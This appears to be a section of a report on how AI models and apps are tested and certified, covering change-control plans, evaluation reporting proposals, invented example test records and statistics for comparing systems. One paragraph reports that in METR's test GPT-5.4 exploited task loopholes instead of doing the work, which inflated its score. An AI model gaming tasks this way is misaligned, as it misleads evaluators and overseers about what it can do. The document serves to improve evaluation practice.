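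A badly designed legal duty may also achieve little. CDT cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. These objections count against broad certificates that call a model "safe", but they are less serious for a narrow claim with an established test, such as how often a particular product recognises a stroke on a brain scan.

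### Approving changes in advance

For narrow products, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a way to allow updates without a new application each time. A manufacturer of a medical device that uses AI can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. The FDA's guidance of December 2024 asks for three parts:

- **Planned changes.** The manufacturer lists specific modifications, such as retraining the software on images from a new scanner.
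- **Modification protocol.** It explains how it will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, and sets the pass marks in advance.
- **Impact assessment.** It weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, both separately and together.

If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another marketing submission, as long as it follows the protocol and the device stays within its intended use. A significant change outside the plan generally needs a new submission.

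Suppose a plan for stroke-detection software requires the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the software's detection rate to be above 90%. A retrained version detects 92% of strokes in a test. With 1,000 stroke cases, the interval starts at about 90.3%, so the manufacturer may release the update. With only 200 cases, it starts at about 88.2%, so the manufacturer must keep the old version or collect more evidence. Because the FDA agreed to the rule beforehand, the manufacturer can't relax it after seeing the result.

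The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. A substantial modification normally requires a new conformity assessment, but changes that the provider specified in the original assessment do not count as substantial.

An AI company could adopt the same approach for an assistant that advises people with emergency symptoms. The certificate would name the approved configuration and list permitted changes, such as switching to a new model that passes an agreed test. The company would have to keep the old configuration running until the replacement passed. If it built the assistant on another provider's model, it would also need that provider's cooperation. A company that relied on gemini-2.5-pro and missed Google's rerouting notice could have had an untested model in its product from 1 December.

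The approach is much harder to apply to ChatGPT or Claude as a whole. People use them for so many purposes that no single test set could define acceptable performance. A new model generation may also have abilities that nobody anticipated when the plan was written, and an assessor cannot approve a change in advance without knowing what risks to test for.

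## How to record what was tested

Few AI products have a certificate, so readers usually have to judge a test from its report. Since 2025, several organisations have published advice on what such a report should contain. They agree on most of the technical details, but only some say the report should state who paid for the test or who could block its publication.

### The reporting proposals compared

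*Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is guidance for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests. Government institutes from nine countries and the EU completed it in July 2026. *What information should AI evaluators share?* is companion guidance from the Canadian AI Safety Institute, part of the government department ISED. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives the views of OpenAI, whose own models outsiders test.

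Researchers have made two further proposals. *Audit Cards*, by Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), focuses on the circumstances of a test, such as the evaluators' access and pay. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), sets out 28 criteria for companies' reports on their models' chemical and biological abilities.

| Proposal | Identity of the system | Settings and procedure | Independence |
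|---|---|---|---|
| Network guidance | Model version, provider, known serving details | Prompts, sampling, reasoning effort, safeguards, code commit, full logs | Not covered |
| Canadian guidance | Version and relevant settings | Method, grader model and prompt, human checks, confidence intervals | Conflicts of interest, but not publication terms |
| OpenAI playbook | Model, tools, harness and safeguards, but no snapshot or test date | Budget, reasoning setting, methods for drawing out abilities, validity checks | Not covered |
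| Audit Cards | Version, parts tested and parts excluded | Access and resources, with technical detail left to other guides | Selection, pay, contracts and conflicts |
| STREAM | Exact versions, and whether they match the released one | Safeguards, grader and its prompt, number of runs, uncertainty | Affiliations of graders and test designers, but not funding |

STREAM has the strictest rule on model versions. A company must state whether it tested the version it released, and for full marks it must estimate any difference in ability. Following such a rule would have revealed at launch that the released versions of o3 and Llama 4 Maverick differed from the announced ones. But McCaslin and colleagues stress that they assess only the reporting, so a company could meet every criterion by thoroughly describing a poor test.

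OpenAI gives the most useful advice on harnesses and budgets. It cites a UK test of hacking ability in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. It therefore recommends that evaluators measuring a model's abilities use the strongest realistic set-up. This is the cautious choice for testing whether a model is dangerous. It also produces higher scores, which benefit a company that sells capable models.

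NIST, the US standards institute, is preparing a broader guide. It published a draft, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The Network built on this draft and refers readers to it for more detail on prompts, settings and scoring. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) praises the draft's treatment of AI agents, including limits on their tokens, time and cost, but objects that it gives no guidance on when to repeat a test or how to use results for certification. Researchers at Princeton University wanted the guide to make reliability an aim of testing, since accuracy alone is not enough.

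None of the five proposals in the table mentions the customer's region, the account tier or the identifier the API returns with an answer. Yet two customers can get different models under one product name, as ChatGPT's free and paying users did in July 2026. The proposals also offer little help to someone testing an app that hides its version.

Companies and evaluators have often left out basic details. Staufer and colleagues examined 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025. Seven described the evaluators' access and resources, and three covered conflicts of interest, contracts or how the evaluators were chosen. Those three mostly discussed people hired to provide human scores for comparison. No report stated what changes would make its findings obsolete.

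In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had helped write STREAM. None of the reports included an example question or fully described how the company had drawn out the model's abilities.

OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picked a single correct answer. The test's designers later recommended a harder format, in which the model must find every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format had hidden the newer model's progress, and OpenAI's report did not warn readers that this could happen.

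### A practical test record

The record below combines the proposals and adds the details about identity that they lack. Each group of entries helps readers detect a particular kind of error.

| What to record | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|
| **Claim:** what the test is meant to show, and which changes would end the claim's validity | Someone stretches a narrow or old result |
| **Identity:** identifiers requested and returned, host, region, account tier, dates and times | An alias moved, a host rerouted requests, or other customers get a different model |
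| **Product layer:** system prompt, tools, filters | The tester credits the model with an effect of the product's instructions or filters |
| **Generation settings:** temperature and related settings, reasoning effort, output limit | One model had more computation, or the limit cut its answers short |
| **Harness:** code commit, prompt templates, retries, total budget | New test software looks like a change in the model |
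| **Grading:** grader model and version, grading prompt, human checks | The grader was lenient, biased or updated halfway |
| **Runs and failures:** all runs, including discarded ones, with time-outs, refusals and empty answers | The tester published the best of several runs, or mishandled missing answers |
| **Raw outputs:** every answer, with its time and returned identifier | The grader marked answers wrongly, or the tester quoted unusual ones |
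| **Independence:** who chose the test, who paid, who supplied access, who could edit, delay or block the report | Someone with a stake in the result influenced it |

An alias may point to a different snapshot from one day to the next, and some APIs name the snapshot in each response. Testers should therefore record both the identifier they requested and the one the API returned. The returned name is only the provider's claim about which snapshot answered, but it can reveal an announced switch that the tester missed. Testers should also record the time of each answer so that readers can compare the results with the provider's changelog and incident reports.

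Research papers, like companies' own reports, need to identify models more precisely. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and computer security. In more than a fifth, readers could not tell exactly which model the researchers had used. Evertz and colleagues recommend giving the snapshot, commit ID or access date, plus the level of quantization for an open-weight model.

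The grader is also a model, so the record should include its version and settings. If the tester calls the grader through an alias, its provider could change the underlying model partway through the test and make the grading stricter. ISED calls for the grader's version and prompt, and a description of how extensively people checked its verdicts.

Reviewing raw outputs can substantially change a headline result. OpenAI describes METR's test of how long a task GPT-5.4 could complete, measured by the time a person would need. METR first estimated about 13 hours. Its staff then reviewed the successful attempts and found that the model had exploited loopholes in some tasks instead of doing the work. Excluding those attempts, which a reader with only the final scores could not have identified, reduced the estimate to about six hours.

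Funding and publication rights should be recorded separately. A university might take no money from a company but sign a contract that lets the company block the report, or it might accept free access with no conditions. Free API credit should be recorded as support. Readers learn more from a short statement such as "the company saw the report a week early and could not change it" than from the word "independent".

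### An invented record for an API model

In this example, a university tests an invented model, Fenwick 3, with the 200 emergency-symptom prompts used earlier. It runs each prompt five times.

| Entry | Details |
|---|---|
| Claim | How often the model tells users with emergency symptoms to call an ambulance |
| Identifier requested | fenwick-3, an alias |
| Identifier returned | fenwick-3-2026-09-14 in runs 1–4; fenwick-3-2026-11-11 in run 5 |
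| Host, region and account | Fenwick's own API, EU endpoint, pay-as-you-go account |
| Times (UTC) | Runs 1–4: 10 November 2026, 08:00–16:10; run 5: 12 November, 08:00–10:05 |
| Product layer | No system prompt or tools; Fenwick's default filters, which it does not describe |
| Settings | Temperature 1, medium reasoning effort, limit of 1,000 output tokens |
| Harness | Commit 7c1e0a4, with all prompt templates |
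| Grader | quarry-2-2026-06-02, prompt published; a nurse regraded 100 random answers and disagreed on four |
| Passes in each run | 181, 179, 183, 180, 168; no runs discarded |
| Failures | Seven time-outs, retried successfully; ten answers cut off and marked wrong, nine of them in run 5 |
| Raw outputs | All 1,000 answers, with times and returned identifiers |
| Funding and publication | University paid; Fenwick saw the report a week early and could not change or block it |
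| Expiry | Applies only to the named snapshot; retest after any announced change to its serving software or filters |

The average pass rate across all five runs, 89.1%, mixes two snapshots. The returned identifiers show that the alias switched from the September snapshot to the November snapshot between 10 and 12 November. The September snapshot passed 723 of 800 times, or 90.4%, and the November snapshot has only one run.

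Run 5 had about 13 fewer passes than the average of the other runs. That gap is nearly four times its standard error, estimated from how much the answers to each prompt varied in the first four runs. The November snapshot therefore probably did worse under these settings. The output limit may be the reason. The failures entry lists nine answers that reached it, and if all nine would otherwise have passed, the score would have been 177, close to the rest. Rerunning the test with a higher limit could check this.

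The tester also has to avoid overstating the precision of the 90.4%. Four answers to one prompt provide less evidence than answers to four different prompts, because some prompts are harder than others. Suppose that 164 prompts passed all four times, 14 passed three times, eight passed twice, nine passed once and five never passed. The tester should work out each prompt's pass rate, then calculate the standard error from those 200 rates. The standard error is about 1.7 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of 87.1% to 93.6%. Treating the 800 answers as independent would give 88.3% to 92.4%, which is too narrow.

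A fair summary would read, "On 10 November 2026, fenwick-3-2026-09-14 gave the right advice in 90.4% of answers to these 200 prompts (95% interval 87.1% to 93.6%)." The summary should link to the full record, since the settings and filters also affect the result.

### An invented record for an app with a hidden version

Testers of a consumer app often cannot see the model identifier, system prompt or temperature. The best substitute is to record everything visible and repeat a few fixed prompts throughout the test. In this example, a consumer group tests a fictional health app called Tansy.

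| Entry | Details |
|---|---|
| Product | Tansy for Android, version 8.4.1, build 22817 |
| Model | Not disclosed; the app displays only the label "Smart" |
| Accounts and place | Three new free accounts, chat memory off, Manchester, English |
| Dates and times | 16–20 November 2026, 09:00–17:00 UTC each day |
| Product layer and settings | Default settings; system prompt and filters hidden; the app sometimes searched the web, and testers could not prevent this |
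| Main test | 60 prompts, each in two new chats on different days; 96 of 120 answers passed |
| Failures | Four chats ended in an error message; testers repeated them the next day |
| Anchor prompts | 20 fixed prompts, run once on every account each day; 51, 52, 49, 51 and 50 passes out of 60 |
| Grading | Two nurses who did not know the date of each answer; a third settled disagreements |
| Raw outputs | Screen recordings, screenshots of every answer and of the version page, copied text |
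| Funding and publication | Consumer group paid; Tansy's maker had no role and did not see the report early |

The app's build number identifies only the software on the phone, but the model runs on the company's servers, so the company can replace it without changing the build number. Screenshots preserve warnings, links and emergency-call buttons that copied text would lose. The testers did not ask the chatbot to name its model, because such answers are unreliable.

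Anchor prompts are a small, fixed set of prompts that the tester repeats to look for changes during the test. Tansy's daily scores are steady and show no sign of a large change. But the difference between two days' scores has a standard error of up to 6.5 percentage points, so only a change of about 13 points would stand out. A drop like GPT-4's collapse at counting happy numbers would have been visible in the scores, but a five-point change could easily go unnoticed. Comparing the three accounts can also show whether the company is giving different versions to different users.

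The group should keep its claim narrow: "Between 16 and 20 November 2026, the free Android version of Tansy gave the right advice in 96 of 120 scripted chats from Manchester." Because the chats used only 60 different prompts, the 95% interval around the 80% pass rate could run from about 70% to 90%. The result does not support the headline "Tansy misses one emergency in five", because the app may have changed since then and real patients may describe their symptoms differently. NIST's *Outline* (2025), a plan for a testing standard, treats all evaluation results as time-bound and says this limitation is especially pronounced for AI.

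If a later tester reruns the anchors and gets a clearly different score, the product's behaviour has changed. A similar score would not prove that the model is the same.

### Rules for comparing two systems

A comparison needs a record like this for each system, and it also matters when each one was tested. If the versions are unknown, an old comparison can be useless to a buyer, however many prompts the tester used.

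Testers should alternate between the products they are comparing instead of finishing one before starting the other. Suppose a tester runs product A on Monday and product B on Thursday, and grades each product's answers the same day. If an update to the grader on Wednesday makes it stricter by four percentage points, product B will appear four points worse than it should. If the tester instead sends each prompt to both products within a few minutes, in random order, and grades the two answers together, the update affects both products alike.

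Alternating does not stop a product from changing during the test. To check for this, the tester can run a preselected subset of prompts at the start and again at the end. With 50 prompts run five times each time and a pass rate near 90%, the difference between the start and end scores has a standard error of at most 2.7 points. The check would usually reveal a ten-point drop but would often miss a three-point drop. If the provider allows it, the tester can catch smaller changes with the statistical methods described earlier.

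Whether testers should use the same settings for both systems depends on the claim they want to support. The Network says that testers should always score outputs in the same way, but may adapt prompts to each model when they want to measure its best performance. For a controlled comparison, OpenAI recommends fixing the tasks, scoring and budget, and using either one harness for every system or a standard set of harnesses chosen in advance. If each system has its own optimised set-up, the report should say so. A missing label led to confusion over GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores.

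A tester must not adjust the prompts using the questions that produce the final score. The Network calls doing so one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests exploring with two to five questions, tuning on 70–80% of the set and scoring on the remaining 20–30%. Splitting a small test this way makes the score less precise. If only 50 of the 200 emergency prompts remain for the final score, a pass rate of 90% has a standard error of 4.2 points, twice the error with all 200. Someone who does not plan to adjust anything should keep all 200 for scoring. If the tester adjusts the set-up, each system should get the same amount of effort.

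The report should give the difference between the systems' scores and a confidence interval for that difference. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its true success rate on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87 may not be better.

Question-by-question results can settle some of these doubts. Take the two customer-service chatbots from the earlier example, which failed 36 and 21 of the same 300 prompts. From the totals alone, the 95% interval for the five-point difference runs from 0.3 to 9.7 points. Suppose the saved answers show that 18 prompts defeated both products, 18 defeated only A and three defeated only B. Because many prompts were hard for both, the standard error falls to

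√(18 + 3 − (18 − 3)² / 300) / 300 = 0.015

or 1.5 points, and the interval narrows to between 2.1 and 7.9 points. The tester gains this precision just by keeping the results for each prompt. For larger studies, NIST has published more elaborate statistical methods, which it demonstrated on 22 models and three benchmarks.

When a provider announces a change to either product, the tester should repeat the comparison or withdraw it. Rerunning both products is safer than rerunning only the changed one, because the harness or grader may have changed since the first test. For example, when METR expanded its set of tasks and moved to new testing software, it reported the change and evaluated models again under the new set-up, so readers would not mistake a change in measurement for progress in the models.

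### What testers can withhold

A complete record takes work, and some of its contents can cause harm if published. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that the extra reporting could burden organisations, particularly small ones. The Network does not settle which steps evaluators with little money should put first. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises advice from France's AI evaluation institute, which recommends starting from the decision the test will inform and running a light test before a deep one.

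Most of the record is easy to keep. Testing software can save identifiers, times, settings and answers automatically, and 1,000 answers of 500 words take up only about three megabytes. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample entries for STREAM and found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria. Repeated runs and human checks of the grader are the expensive parts. A tester with a small budget should first save the answers, the returned identifiers and the times, because nobody can recover them later.

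Leaked questions are a more serious problem, because companies may train later models on them. ISED recommends withholding a large proportion of the questions, because developers can use the released ones to generate similar questions for training. Raw outputs need the same protection, since an answer often repeats the question. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing at least one example to show readers what the test is like. The tester could give the remaining questions and answers to an outside reviewer who has no stake in the result.

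Companies may also want to protect trade secrets, such as a system prompt or the design of a filter. OpenAI makes its list of reporting details subject to "any security or confidentiality concerns", which leaves a company a lot of room to decide what to withhold. A narrower exception would let the company hide a component's contents but require a unique label for each version. If two reports both list "filter version 41", readers learn that the filter was the same without learning how it works. Readers would still have to trust the company to change the label whenever it changed the filter, unless it offered cryptographic attestation.

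Some test material is dangerous. A benchmark on biological weapons may contain laboratory instructions, and a report on jailbreaks may show people how to defeat a model's safeguards. ISED distinguishes three audiences: the public, which gets enough information to understand the result; trusted bodies such as government institutes, which can see more under suitable controls; and the developer, which gets the details it needs to fix the fault.

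STREAM similarly lets a company leave hazardous details out of its public report without losing marks if it shows them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and includes that party's statement about them. This works only if the party is independent and says what it checked. For example, "we regraded 200 randomly chosen answers and disagreed with six" is a stronger statement than "we reviewed the questions".

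None of these objections applies to the whole record. A company with a good reason to withhold the test questions can still publish the dates of the test, the number of runs and who paid for it, because these details do not help anyone build a weapon or copy a product.
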